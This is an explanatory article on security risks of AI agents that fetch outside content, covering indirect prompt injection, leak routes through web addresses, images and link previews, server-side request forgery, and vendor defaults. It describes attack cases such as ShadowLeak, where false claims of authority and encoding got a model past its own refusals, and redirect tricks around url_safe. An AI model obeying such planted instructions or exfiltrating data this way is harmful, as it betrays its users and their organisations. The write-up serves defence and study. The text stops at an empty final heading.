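# Security risks of AI agents and enterprise AI products that fetch outside content

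## How an AI system fetches outside content and how that can be abused

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task is finished. Many of those actions fetch text from sources such as web pages, emails, forms that customers filled in or the output of other programs. Outside content is text that neither the agent's user nor its operator wrote. Agents need it because a model's training data ends at some date and much office work involves handling what other people send.

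A stranger can exploit an agent's access by putting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The stranger usually has no access to the user's mailbox or company files, but the agent often does, and its model can act on those instructions. The potential damage depends on the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or send data to with its tools, permissions and network position.

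### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the city museum opens on Friday. The application, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model this question, the operator's standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. The model itself cannot open a network connection. As OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, it can return a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Here the tool call names a page-fetching tool and gives the address of the museum's site.

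The application passes the address to an HTTP client, the software that sends web requests and receives replies. A web request has an address and a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting. It also has headers, which can include a cookie or an access token (a stored credential that lets software act on an account without a password). Some requests also have a body, which can hold a form or a whole file. The museum's server sends back a status code and the page.

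The application then sends the model a second request containing the tool definitions, the original question, the tool call and the text of the page. The model either answers or makes another tool call, and the application can repeat the cycle as often as the task requires.

The page gives only the usual hours and links to a separate notice about holidays, so the model makes a second tool call to fetch the notice. The user would want this, but it is also the first time a stranger's text has determined where the agent goes next. Every tool call passes through the application's code before reaching the network, so a developer can have the code check the address, refuse the call or ask the user first. If the code simply executes whatever call the model returns, the choice of what to fetch is left to the model, and people whose pages it has read can influence that choice.

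### Why a model can act on a stranger's text

The museum's page reaches the model in the same form as the user's question. Software splits all the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and puts them in one sequence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes everything as "glued together" and argues that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

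Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which deliver the visitor's text separately from the command so that the database never runs it. Language models have no equivalent protection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as part of its task. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give the recruiter's instructions priority. In David C's view, these measures try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, since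 the model only predicts the next token.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this attack indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in outside content so that a model reading it acts on them. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues built a test application that gave OpenAI's models tools for searching, viewing the user's current page, fetching a URL, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. They prepared all the content in advance, and the application could not contact real systems. They also tested Bing Chat (Microsoft's search chatbot) and GitHub Copilot (which completes programmers' code).

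The planted instructions steered the models, usually for the rest of the session. Bing Chat also acted on text that its filters would have blocked if a user had typed it into the chat window. With the note-keeping tool, an instruction survived a reset because the model had saved it in its notes and acted on it again when it read them in a new session. These demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but did not report success rates. The effect on code completion was fragile and much weaker in larger programs.

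Models have since become harder to fool. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. It also describes an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that read like a routine message about staffing and worked in half of the tests with one user request. Filters that look for malicious text have trouble with such an email because they have to recognise a lie, often without knowing the circumstances.

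OpenAI thinks that a maximally intelligent model would resist deception better than a human employee, though using one may not always be feasible or affordable. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely remove models' vulnerability to deception. Both still give similar advice, which is that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do.

### Sources, sinks and data exfiltration

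Security engineers analyse such attacks in terms of sources, which let outsiders influence the agent, and sinks, which are capabilities, such as sending data, that become harmful under that influence. An attacker needs both. For example, incoming email is a source, and the power to make payments is a sink. Lecture slides from UT Austin apply the terms to agents with access to a computer. A web page or a proposed code change can be a source, while the command line, the network and cloud accounts are sinks. The slides also count a stale file as a source, so the misleading text need not come from an attacker.

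Most of the attacks that OpenAI sees developed against ChatGPT aim at data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to an outsider. A tool that can only read web pages may be enough for this. A web address can contain a search term, a name or any other short text, and the site receives all of it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that website operators commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If a web address contains a customer's email address, the request delivers it to the site even if the server returns an error. The user may notice nothing, because applications also send requests in the background to load an image or preview a link. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that read operations could carry information out.

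### Three levels of access

The size of this channel depends on how freely the model can compose a request. In the most restricted setup, the model chooses only the search words and can read only results from a search index, a collection of web pages that a search company gathered earlier. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode of this kind for organisations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT can open a page only if OpenAI's index or cache already holds it. The page's owner receives no request at that moment and learns nothing from the search.

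Index search therefore gives the agent another source, since OpenAI warns that stored pages can still contain malicious instructions, but it adds very little as a sink. The search words still go to whoever runs the index. On Microsoft's cloud platform they go to the Bing search service, and Microsoft's *Web search* says the company's Data Protection Addendum does not cover them. Developers may also have more access enabled than they realise. The tool described in OpenAI's *Web search* uses the live internet unless a developer sets it to cached results, and with reasoning models it can open pages as well as search.

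A tool that fetches a given address goes further, because its HTTP client contacts a server that a stranger may own. The agent can then read current pages, but it can also send data out. A simple fetch tool cannot submit a form or upload a file, so any data it sends has to fit into the address. It therefore matters who can supply that address. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the company's model Claude cannot make up addresses. It can fetch only those that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search results, and that are no longer than 250 characters.

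This stops the model from simply attaching private text to an address. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher had found a flaw in the design.

A model with a general HTTP client can choose the address, method and content of each request. An agent that can run commands on a networked computer can usually do the same, since common command-line programs send web requests. Such an agent can upload an entire file at once, place an order, delete a record in an online service or try addresses that no search engine lists. Outside text can therefore lead it to change other systems as well as leak data.

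Vendors can grant this level of access in parts. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, its coding agent Codex has no internet access by default once a cloud task is set up. A developer who switches access on can limit it to an allowlist of permitted destinations. The developer can also permit only the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which request information, and block those that submit or change it, such as POST and DELETE. Blocking POST prevents ordinary uploads, but data can still leave inside the address of a GET request, and only the allowlist limits where that request can go.

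### Which machine sends the request, and with whose credentials

A request that is harmless when sent from one computer can be a serious risk when sent from another. The sending machine's position in the network determines which addresses it can reach, and the credentials in the request determine what it can obtain or change there.

| Machine that sends the request | What it can typically reach | Credentials the request may carry |
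|---|---|---|
| The user's browser | Public sites and devices on the user's own network | The user's logins, through cookies |
| The vendor's server | Public sites, and the vendor's internal systems if nothing blocks them | The vendor's own accounts, or tokens that users have granted |
| A server on a company network | Public sites, internal tools and databases | A service account, sometimes with access to many employees' data |
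| A sandbox | Whatever its operator permits | None, or tokens for the task at hand |

A browser agent works in sessions that the user has already opened, so a bank's website may treat its requests as the customer's own. Fortune (2025) described how hidden text on a web page might lead the agent to share the user's emails or drain a bank account. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advises people to use browser agents in logged-out mode when possible. This takes away the credentials, but the agent is still on the user's network, and it can no longer do many of the tasks people would want it for.

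When an AI system fetches content from a server, the greater concern is often what that server can reach on its network. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means causing a server to send a request to an address its operator did not intend, often inside a private network. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, illustrates it with a service that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. The server can open pages on the company's internal network that the visitor cannot, and it passes the result back. An attacker who cannot see the result may still learn something from the status code or from how long the request takes. Checking only the first address is not enough, because a website can redirect the server to a different one.

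An agent's fetch tool is much like the image service, except that a model supplies the address and outside content can influence the model. Even if the model resisted every planted instruction, the flaw would remain, because an ordinary user could ask for the internal address directly. The flaw should be fixed in the code that accepts addresses and in the network around it, as the flaws found in agent frameworks since 2023 illustrate.

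A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can use. Codex cloud runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says these keep it away from the user's own machine and from unrelated data. GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall by default to reduce the risk that code leaks to outside addresses. A sandbox protects what is outside it, but the agent can still access source code that a developer has copied into it, or a token stored with the code. Whether these can leave the sandbox depends on the network rules.

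### Manipulated agents and compromised products

An attacker can plant text on a web page that manipulates an agent into misusing its own access, without logging in anywhere or stealing a password. The agent's logs may then show a normal account using normal tools. David C compares the manipulated agent to a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged program tricked into acting for someone with fewer privileges. Conventional programs with this flaw can be fixed, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". In the worst case, the attacker can do as much as someone with direct access to the agent's tools.

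Even in that worst case, the attacker can do only what the tools allow, and only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine their text, so David C recommends that operators log tool calls and investigate those that fail.

In a compromised product, by contrast, an intruder takes over the product's access, for example by exploiting a flaw in the server that runs the agent or stealing the access tokens stored there. The intruder doesn't have to manipulate the model, and can bypass its refusals, the confirmation windows and the limits built into each tool by using the tokens directly. If the server holds tokens for many customers, the breach exposes all of those customers.

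An assistant might have a single tool, which creates calendar appointments, but hold a stored token that also permits reading every employee's mail because an administrator approved broad permissions during installation. A manipulated agent could fill calendars with false appointments, while an intruder who held the token could read the mail. If the company looked only at the assistant's tools, it would rate the product as nearly harmless and miss the risk of an intruder using the token.

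Operators deal with manipulation by restricting the agent's tools and requiring approval for risky actions. After an intrusion, they have to revoke the tokens and repair the server, and narrower permissions beforehand would have reduced the loss. Manipulation can also lead to compromise. If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores the tokens, a planted instruction may be enough to make it send the tokens to the attacker.

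### Counting leak routes

When an agent is manipulated, every pairing of a private store it can read with a channel it can send data through is a possible leak route. In a hypothetical sales firm, an assistant can read six private stores (the mailbox, calendar, shared drive, customer database, internal chat and contract archive) and has one outgoing channel, a tool that fetches web pages. If the firm then allows the assistant to send email, the number of possible routes doubles from six to twelve, even though the assistant can read nothing new.

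With *p* private stores and *c* outgoing channels, there are *p* × *c* routes. Each new channel adds *p* routes, and each new store adds *c*. If the firm disconnects the contract archive, 5 × 2 = 10 routes remain. If it instead withdraws permission to send email, 6 remain, and if it closes both channels, none remain.

The number of routes doesn't measure how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do, and a leaked contract may matter far more than a leaked calendar. Channels are also easy to undercount. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, can pass information to an outsider as a direct request can. If the firm's chat window loads images from any web address and shows links to any web address, the assistant has four channels and 24 routes.

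Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025 is a short test based on the same idea. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The sales assistant meets all three conditions because it can access the six stores, reads incoming mail and web pages, and can send requests and email.

Sometimes one component is enough to make an attack possible. Willison's example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. The server could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

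Willison also lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of leak in named products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. People who combine tools from different makers cannot count on such fixes, because no single vendor controls the combination.

The test covers only data theft. An assistant with no outgoing channel would pass it but could still delete files on a stranger's instruction. It could also mislead its own user, as Bing Chat did when Greshake and colleagues planted text that made it summarise search results wrongly.

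## Which agents and enterprise products fetch outside content

Products that fetch outside content include chatbots that open links and programs that work through a sales inbox overnight. Most of the differences in their risk come from who can write the content they read, which private data and credentials they hold alongside it, which machine sends the request, and which limits the vendor sets by default. The defaults matter because a customer who changes nothing has only those limits.

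The classes below appear roughly in the order they came into use, though they overlap and older products keep gaining new abilities. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

### Chatbots, frameworks and workplace assistants

Browsing assistants became widely available in 2023. Bing Chat answered questions using search results, and OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT that called other companies' services. Anyone with a website can write text that a browsing assistant may read. At first, these assistants had access to little private data beyond the current conversation, but that has grown. Willison notes that in Claude's chat application, the model also has memories of the user's past conversations.

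When a developer builds on Claude, Anthropic's servers fetch the web pages. Anthropic restricts which addresses Claude may use but sets no default limit on the number of fetches. Developers who want an allowlist of sites have to supply one. The basic fetch tool qualifies for Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement, which does not bind the websites Claude visits.

Developers can add fetching to their own software with agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts such as the well-known LangChain. A loader fetches a page or file and turns it into text for the model, while a request tool lets the model send web requests. These requests come from whichever machine runs the application, often a server inside a company's network. The developer also chooses which data to connect, so two applications built from the same parts can have access to very different systems and data.

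Workplace assistants combine outside content with much more private data. Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on a user's emails, documents and chats, and anyone who can email the user or share a file with them can write some of what it reads. Copilot acts with the user's permissions, so a manipulated Copilot can open only what that user could open, though this may still be extensive. Microsoft advises administrators to look for files and sites that too many people can see. The user must also start or approve any action that would send content out, such as an email, and classifiers check for planted instructions.

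Copilot can also search the web. Administrators can turn search on or off, and it is on by default except in Microsoft's cloud for US government customers. Copilot writes a query of a few words and sends it to Bing without the user's or the company's identifiers. The query never contains a whole file, and it contains the whole prompt only if the prompt is very short.

Even a query of a few words can reveal internal information. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product. Copilot sends Bing the colleague's name and the subject of the decision, although the web has no relevant information. Employees can see the exact queries in Copilot's chat for 24 hours, and administrators can search a log of them.

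### Customer records and low-code workflows

Customer-record and support agents work with a company's customer database. Customers and prospects write much of its content, including the enquiries and complaints the agent has to process. Eight of the 13 enterprise agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed act through connectors to such databases and can update records.

Breeze, a set of agents from the business software company HubSpot, is one product that fetches outside content. By default, its agents ask for approval before acting. The person who sets them up can change this, and an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval. Breeze acts mainly on internal databases and company tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. This makes it harder for data to leave the company, but it protects the records themselves less,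 since the agent's job is to change them.

Low-code builders let office staff assemble an agent from ready-made steps on a diagram. Microsoft lists 2 October 2023 as the general release date of the HTTP request step in its builder, Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft's *Make HTTP requests*, the step can change or delete data in an outside system as well as read it. Administrators have to create a policy to block the step or limit it to certain addresses.

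The workflow tool n8n offers a similar step that a builder can attach to an AI agent as a tool. According to n8n's *HTTP Request*, this step can use stored credentials and send whole files. When a company runs n8n on its own server, the request comes from that server.

SSRF matters most in this setting, yet n8n's *SSRF protection* lists the safeguard as off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, n8n refuses requests to private network ranges, to the server itself and to the metadata address from which a cloud server can obtain its own credentials. For workflows meant to call an internal system, an administrator can allow a single host and keep the rest of the protection.

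### Tool servers, research agents and coding agents

MCP made tools easier to reuse. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to any application that follows the standard. The server can run on the same computer as the application or on a different one. The tools determine whose text the model reads. A calendar server can return text from anyone who sends an invitation, and a browsing server can return text from any site.

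The application that connects to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server determines whether a person gets to approve a tool call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) notes that the standard does not specify an approval step and contrasts two open-source chat programs. NextChat passes the model's tool calls directly to the server and only logs them. ChatMCP opens a window before each call, where the user must allow or cancel it.

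Research agents use search and fetch tools many times to answer one question. The agent searches, opens some of the results, searches again based on what it has read, and then writes a report. A long task therefore gives many authors a chance to influence where the agent goes next. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found that 12 advertise research or the synthesis of information. They also found that one product can offer both ordinary chat, in which the user directs each turn, and a "deep research" mode that works largely alone, so a user who switches modes may give up far more control than is apparent from the menu.

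Coding agents read code, error reports and documentation. Repository bots do the same on services such as GitHub, where developers keep shared code. On a public project, anyone may be able to file a report. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has defaults that limit what an outsider can do through it. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, only people with write access to the project can start the agent. It can add code only to branches set aside for it, and the person who requested the work cannot approve the result. However, a maintainer who gives the agent an outsider's report still exposes it to text the outsider wrote.

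The agent's firewall comes with a recommended allowlist of sites that host software packages. Anyone can publish on several of these sites, so the list does more to limit where data can go than to limit who can write what the agent reads. If the firewall blocks a request, the agent posts a warning with the address and the command, which can help reviewers notice suspicious activity.

GitHub acknowledges that the default firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover the setup steps that a project configures or MCP servers, so connecting an MCP server to the agent adds a route that the firewall does not control. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall.

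### Browser agents and always-on personal agents

Browser and computer-use agents operate ordinary websites by clicking and typing. They can read anything on those sites, and which accounts they can reach depends on where the browser runs. Perplexity's Comet is a browser on the user's computer, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts.

Staufer and colleagues found large differences in how much control agents leave to the user. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, and its command line has limited network access. Comet works on its own once given a task, and the user cannot easily intervene until it finishes. Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for Comet and no safety evaluation of the agent as a whole. Security researchers had already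 reported several prompt injection flaws in Comet during 2025.

Always-on personal agents combine many of these abilities in one program. OpenClaw, an open-source example, runs on a computer its user controls. Its page-fetching tool is on by default, rejects private hostnames, and rechecks redirects before following them. The tool can only read pages and does not run their scripts, but the agent can use a full browser for sites that require a login.

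OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that if the browser profile has logged-in sessions, the model can access those accounts and their data. By default, the agent uses a separate profile that starts without the user's logins. Users can instead connect their everyday Chrome profile, and for new connections OpenClaw recommends giving the agent access to all ordinary tabs. This is convenient, but it removes much of the benefit of a separate profile.

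The browser also blocks private network addresses by default. Until recently it allowed them, according to GitLab's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026), a vulnerability notice from April. OpenClaw's documentation describes the current check as less than a firewall, because some redirects, pop-ups and background requests can bypass it. Preventing all access to private addresses requires network controls outside the program.

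### The classes compared

| Class and example | Who can write what it reads | Private data and credentials beside it | Machine that sends the request | Documented defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing assistants and research agents: Claude with web search and fetch | Owners of pages that the user names or a search returns | The conversation and any data the developer adds | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic permits only addresses already in the conversation and sets no cap on fetches |
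| Workplace assistants: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email senders, people who share files, web publishers | Mail, files and chats that the user can open | Microsoft's servers | Microsoft leaves web search on; sending content out needs the user's approval |
| Customer-record agents: HubSpot Breeze | Customers and people who fill in forms | Customer records and connected company tools | HubSpot's servers | Approval on, though automatically triggered agents can run without it |
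| Low-code workflows: self-hosted n8n | People who supply a workflow's input, owners of the services it calls | Stored credentials and internal systems | The company's own server | n8n leaves SSRF protection off |
| MCP applications: NextChat | Anyone whose text a connected server returns | Whatever the connected servers can access | The machine that runs the MCP server | Logging, with no approval step |
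| Coding agents: GitHub Copilot cloud agent | People who file reports or publish packages | Source code and a credential for adding code to set branches | A sandbox on GitHub's service | GitHub turns on a firewall, which leaves out MCP servers |
| Browser agents: Perplexity Comet | Owners of any site it visits | Accounts open in the browser | The user's computer | Defences against planted instructions, but no documented sandbox |
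| Personal agents: OpenClaw | Owners of any site it visits, senders of messages it reads | Accounts open in its browser profile | The computer that runs the agent | OpenClaw blocks private addresses and starts with a separate profile |

The entries for Breeze and Comet come from Staufer and colleagues' survey and describe the products as they were at the end of 2025. Majeed and colleagues took the details of NextChat from its source code. The table has no rows for frameworks because most of the answers depend on the developer who uses them.

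The strictest defaults in the table restrict where requests can go but place almost no limits on who wrote the fetched content. n8n and OpenClaw are both self-hosted and can send requests from inside a private network, but only OpenClaw blocks internal addresses by default.

### Requests that nobody asked for

A customer who checks only an agent's list of tools can miss the background requests that link previews and images cause. For a link preview, a participant's device or the chat company's server may send the request before anyone clicks. The reader's browser usually requests images. Switching off the agent's fetch tool doesn't stop these requests, and the agent's log of tool calls may not include them.

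Browsers also make extra requests to save time. Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, can connect to a site before loading a page from it. According to OpenClaw, this has happened with pages that its own rules had refused. OpenClaw now tries to turn the feature off whenever it starts a new browser for the agent, but its documentation describes this as an extra layer of defence and warns that a browser already running may not have the change.

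Indexing, by contrast, brings in outside content by reading pages or company documents ahead of time and storing them for an assistant to search later. If an employee saves a supplier's brochure to a shared drive, the assistant may retrieve a passage from it months later for a colleague who has never heard of the supplier. Microsoft filters Copilot's search of company files by each user's permissions, which determine who may read the brochure but don't identify who wrote it.

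An assistant may also search the web without being asked, as Copilot did with the question about a colleague's shipping decision. To prevent this, an administrator has to turn web search off, because asking employees not to browse would not stop these searches.

### Outside content in forms and tickets

An agent without web access can still read text written by strangers. *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026) lists customer records, support tickets and shared documents as places where instructions can be planted for an agent. The article is a commentary without measurements, but a stranger could plant such instructions by submitting them through an ordinary contact form.

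Suppose a bicycle shop's website has a form with a comments box, and each submission becomes a record in the shop's customer database. When an employee asks the sales agent to summarise the month's enquiries, the agent reads the comments along with other customers' telephone numbers and orders. A stranger's comment now looks like the shop's own data. An allowlist of websites would not have kept it out, because the agent read it from the database rather than from a website.

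The comment box matters more than a date field or a menu with five choices, which can't hold written instructions as long as the shop's server rejects anything but a valid date or a listed choice. Names, job titles and delivery notes are often free text too, so a company that reviews only the comment box may overlook other fields that can hold instructions.

Some agents start work as soon as outside content arrives. Six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, all of them platforms for building business agents, can respond to an event such as a new email or a database change without human involvement. An outsider can therefore both start such an agent and give it text to read by writing to the company.

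RK describes a further complication, in which one agent summarises an outside document and a second agent, which can change a live system, acts on the summary. The second agent may act on what a stranger wrote even if it has no access to email or the web. Anyone assessing the second agent would need to trace its input back to the original source.

### How many agents have outside access

Company surveys give some idea of how widely agents have spread, but they rarely cover what the agents can read. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. An experiment may involve only one team and a few documents, so the 62% figure doesn't show how many companies let agents read outside content.

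The index narrowed 95 candidates to 30 products. Each had to be publicly available, perform general tasks, be able to choose tools and make changes on a computer, and meet a test of public interest, market value or developer prominence. The final list has 12 chat applications, 13 enterprise platforms and five browser agents, and 20 of the 30 support MCP. These proportions apply to leading general-purpose products, not to agents in general, and the list excludes companies' internal agents and products that only write code.

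In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, using data from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from roughly 80,000 in January 2025 to about 14 million in February 2026.

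Stein also separated tools for one service or data source from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Many of them can open the public web, so their share is perhaps the closest available proxy for the share of agents that can read pages written by strangers. The proxy is rough because code execution does not always come with internet access, and a tool that reads only email counts as a single-service tool even though anyone can write to the mailbox.

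Both trends rest on imperfect data. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and treated each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. But someone can install a server, perhaps automatically on a new virtual machine, without an agent ever calling its tools. The figures also leave out servers that run remotely and connectors that vendors build into their chat products. Stein concludes that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out. A language model categorised the tools. Human reviewers agreed with its label for the type of action on 81% of the tools they checked, but with its label for general or narrow purpose on only 72%. The shift towards action is therefore better supported than the smaller rise in general-purpose tools.

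*Exposed by Design* (2026) estimates that anyone could contact more than 21,000 MCP server endpoints over the internet in May 2026, based on data from Censys, a company that scans the internet. The study's own measurements confirmed about 640 separate servers that responded. Of 464 servers confirmed in one run, 193 were unreachable about three days later. These counts exclude servers that run only on a user's own computer, and a reachable server is not necessarily vulnerable.

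Website operators cannot easily count visits from agents, because only seven of the 30 products in the index publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a site could check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from.

### Safeguards in published products

Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub for open-source applications that connect to MCP servers and found 1,723 with at least ten stars, a sign of user interest. Of these, 90.8% log at least part of what happens when a tool runs, 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off, and only 37.2% hold a tool call until someone approves it.

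In most of these applications, the model can use any tool that the user has left on, and the log is mainly useful for working out afterwards what went wrong. The sample is public code and includes no closed commercial products. A language model applied most of the labels. In a check of how well it could identify MCP applications, it agreed with human reviewers on 65 of 68 projects. Each application counts equally in the percentages, however widely it is used.

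Commercial vendors often publish too little for a comparable count. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or virtual machines for nine of the 30 agents and documented defences against prompt injection for seven. They found no documented safeguards against harmful actions for nine. For seven of the 13 enterprise platforms, the documentation described safeguards that customers could set up but no sandbox or other containment. These platforms often connect an agent to a whole company's records, and customers have to set up much of the protection themselves.

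A product may have a safeguard even if the survey found no documentation of it. The survey used public information, did not include product testing, and recorded "none found" when a search turned up nothing. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Customers who depend on the same documents face the same uncertainty. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer has published no results from its own safety tests.

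## Leaks through web addresses, 2023 to 2026

When an agent requests a web address, any private text in that address reaches the site's owner, who can read it in the server's log. The text can be in the path, which identifies a page, or in the query, which holds text such as search terms.

A chatbot can leak data this way even if it has no tool for opening web pages. Models write their answers in Markdown, a simple formatting notation that the application converts into what the user sees. Markdown specifies an image by its web address, and the user's browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears. If a planted instruction leads the model to write an image address that includes details from the conversation, the browser sends those details to the server at that address without the user clicking anything.

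Since 2023, vendors have introduced rules about which addresses their products may request. Researchers found gaps in several of these rules, and the later ones are stricter as a result.

### Image loading in Bing Chat and ChatGPT

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI in early 2023, and to Microsoft because it also affected Bing Chat. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI had no programme to reward such reports at the time and showed little interest in fixing the problem.

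Microsoft applied a fix in May 2023 using a Content Security Policy, a header that a website sends with a page to list the sources from which the browser may load images and other material. The policy generally prevented Bing Chat from loading images. The browser enforces the policy, so it holds even when an attacker fully controls what the model writes.

OpenAI instead began checking individual image addresses in December 2023, using a feature called url_safe that sent an address from ChatGPT's web application to an OpenAI server for a safety check before the image was displayed. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called it "a half-baked solution" because it still let some outside images load, and an attacker might hide data in a part of the address that the check did not examine. The iPhone app lacked the check, and Embrace The Red later found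 that the Mac app also lacked it.

OpenAI did not explain how url_safe classified addresses. Rehberger worked out parts of the process by experiment and presented ways around it at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. The security company Tenable found another gap, described in *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025). The check always accepted addresses at bing.com, but Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the sites they list. Any site in Bing's index therefore had an address that url_safe would accept. Tenable asked OpenAI six times for an update on a fix and published its notice while the flaw was still open.

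Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes links that opened ChatGPT with an outsider's prompt already filled in, which ChatGPT then submitted automatically. After this report, OpenAI improved the url_safe check in April 2025 and added protection against automatic submission. Further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks that Rehberger had demonstrated.

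A Content Security Policy can also fail if nobody maintains its list of trusted domains. Willison describes a case at Salesforce, whose customer-record software includes an AI assistant. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and planted instructions in a sales lead. When a user asked the assistant about that lead, an image request sent other leads' email addresses to the researchers' server. Salesforce then audited and corrected the list. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* classes EchoLeak and SearchLeak, two flaws in Microsoft's workplace assistants, as the same kind of image leak.

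### Link previews in messaging apps

Image rules apply to the AI vendor's own chat window, but many people talk to agents through other companies' messaging apps. Slack and Discord automatically fetch any page linked in a chat so they can show a preview with its title and a picture. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, August 2024) explained that a manipulated chatbot could post an address containing private data, and that fetching the preview would send the data to the attacker. Rehberger pointed out that developers can turn off previews for the messages an application posts to Slack.

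The problem was still present in early 2026. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its user's own computer, leaked data under default settings when used with the messaging app Telegram. One OpenClaw setting turns off link previews. PromptArmor's test site received no data after that change, although a user who clicks the link still sends the data.

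Neither company can easily solve the problem alone, because the messaging company has to offer a way to turn link previews off, and the agent's developer has to use it or pass the choice on to the user. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer the setting for individual chats, so that people could turn previews off only in chats that include an agent.

### ShadowLeak

By 2025, ChatGPT could open web pages itself while working with a user's private data. Its Deep Research mode, which OpenAI launched that February, gathers material for reports, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Researchers at the security company Radware showed that one email could make Deep Research leak the contents of a mailbox.

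The email in Radware's *ShadowLeak* looked like a routine message about a company restructuring, but it contained instructions that could be invisible to a human reader. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the agent read this email along with a genuine message from the personnel department. It then opened a web address that pointed to the researchers' server and included an employee's name and home address. The user did not have to click anything, and nothing on the screen showed that the agent had opened the web address.

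The model rejected the researchers' first, direct requests as malicious. Later it searched for the suspicious address instead of opening it, and it refused to put readable personal details into an address. The researchers got past these refusals by making false claims of authority and urgency, and by having the model encode the details first. According to Radware, the software carrying out the request then received only what looked like a harmless string of characters.

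Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. Its advisory of 18 September, *ShadowLeak* (2025), puts a simpler version's success rate at roughly half. The restructuring email appears to be the one that OpenAI later described as working in half of its tests. The attack was a proof of concept. Radware sells protection against this kind of threat, but OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

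Earlier leaks had depended on the user's browser to load an image. Here the request came from OpenAI's own servers, so the company whose mail leaked could not detect it by monitoring its own network. The url_safe check did not help either, because Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that the agent opened directly.

Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail but expects the same pattern to work with any connected source that outsiders can write to, including calendar invitations and shared files. It recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this much less effective than checking whether the agent's actions still match the user's request.

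### ZombieAgent

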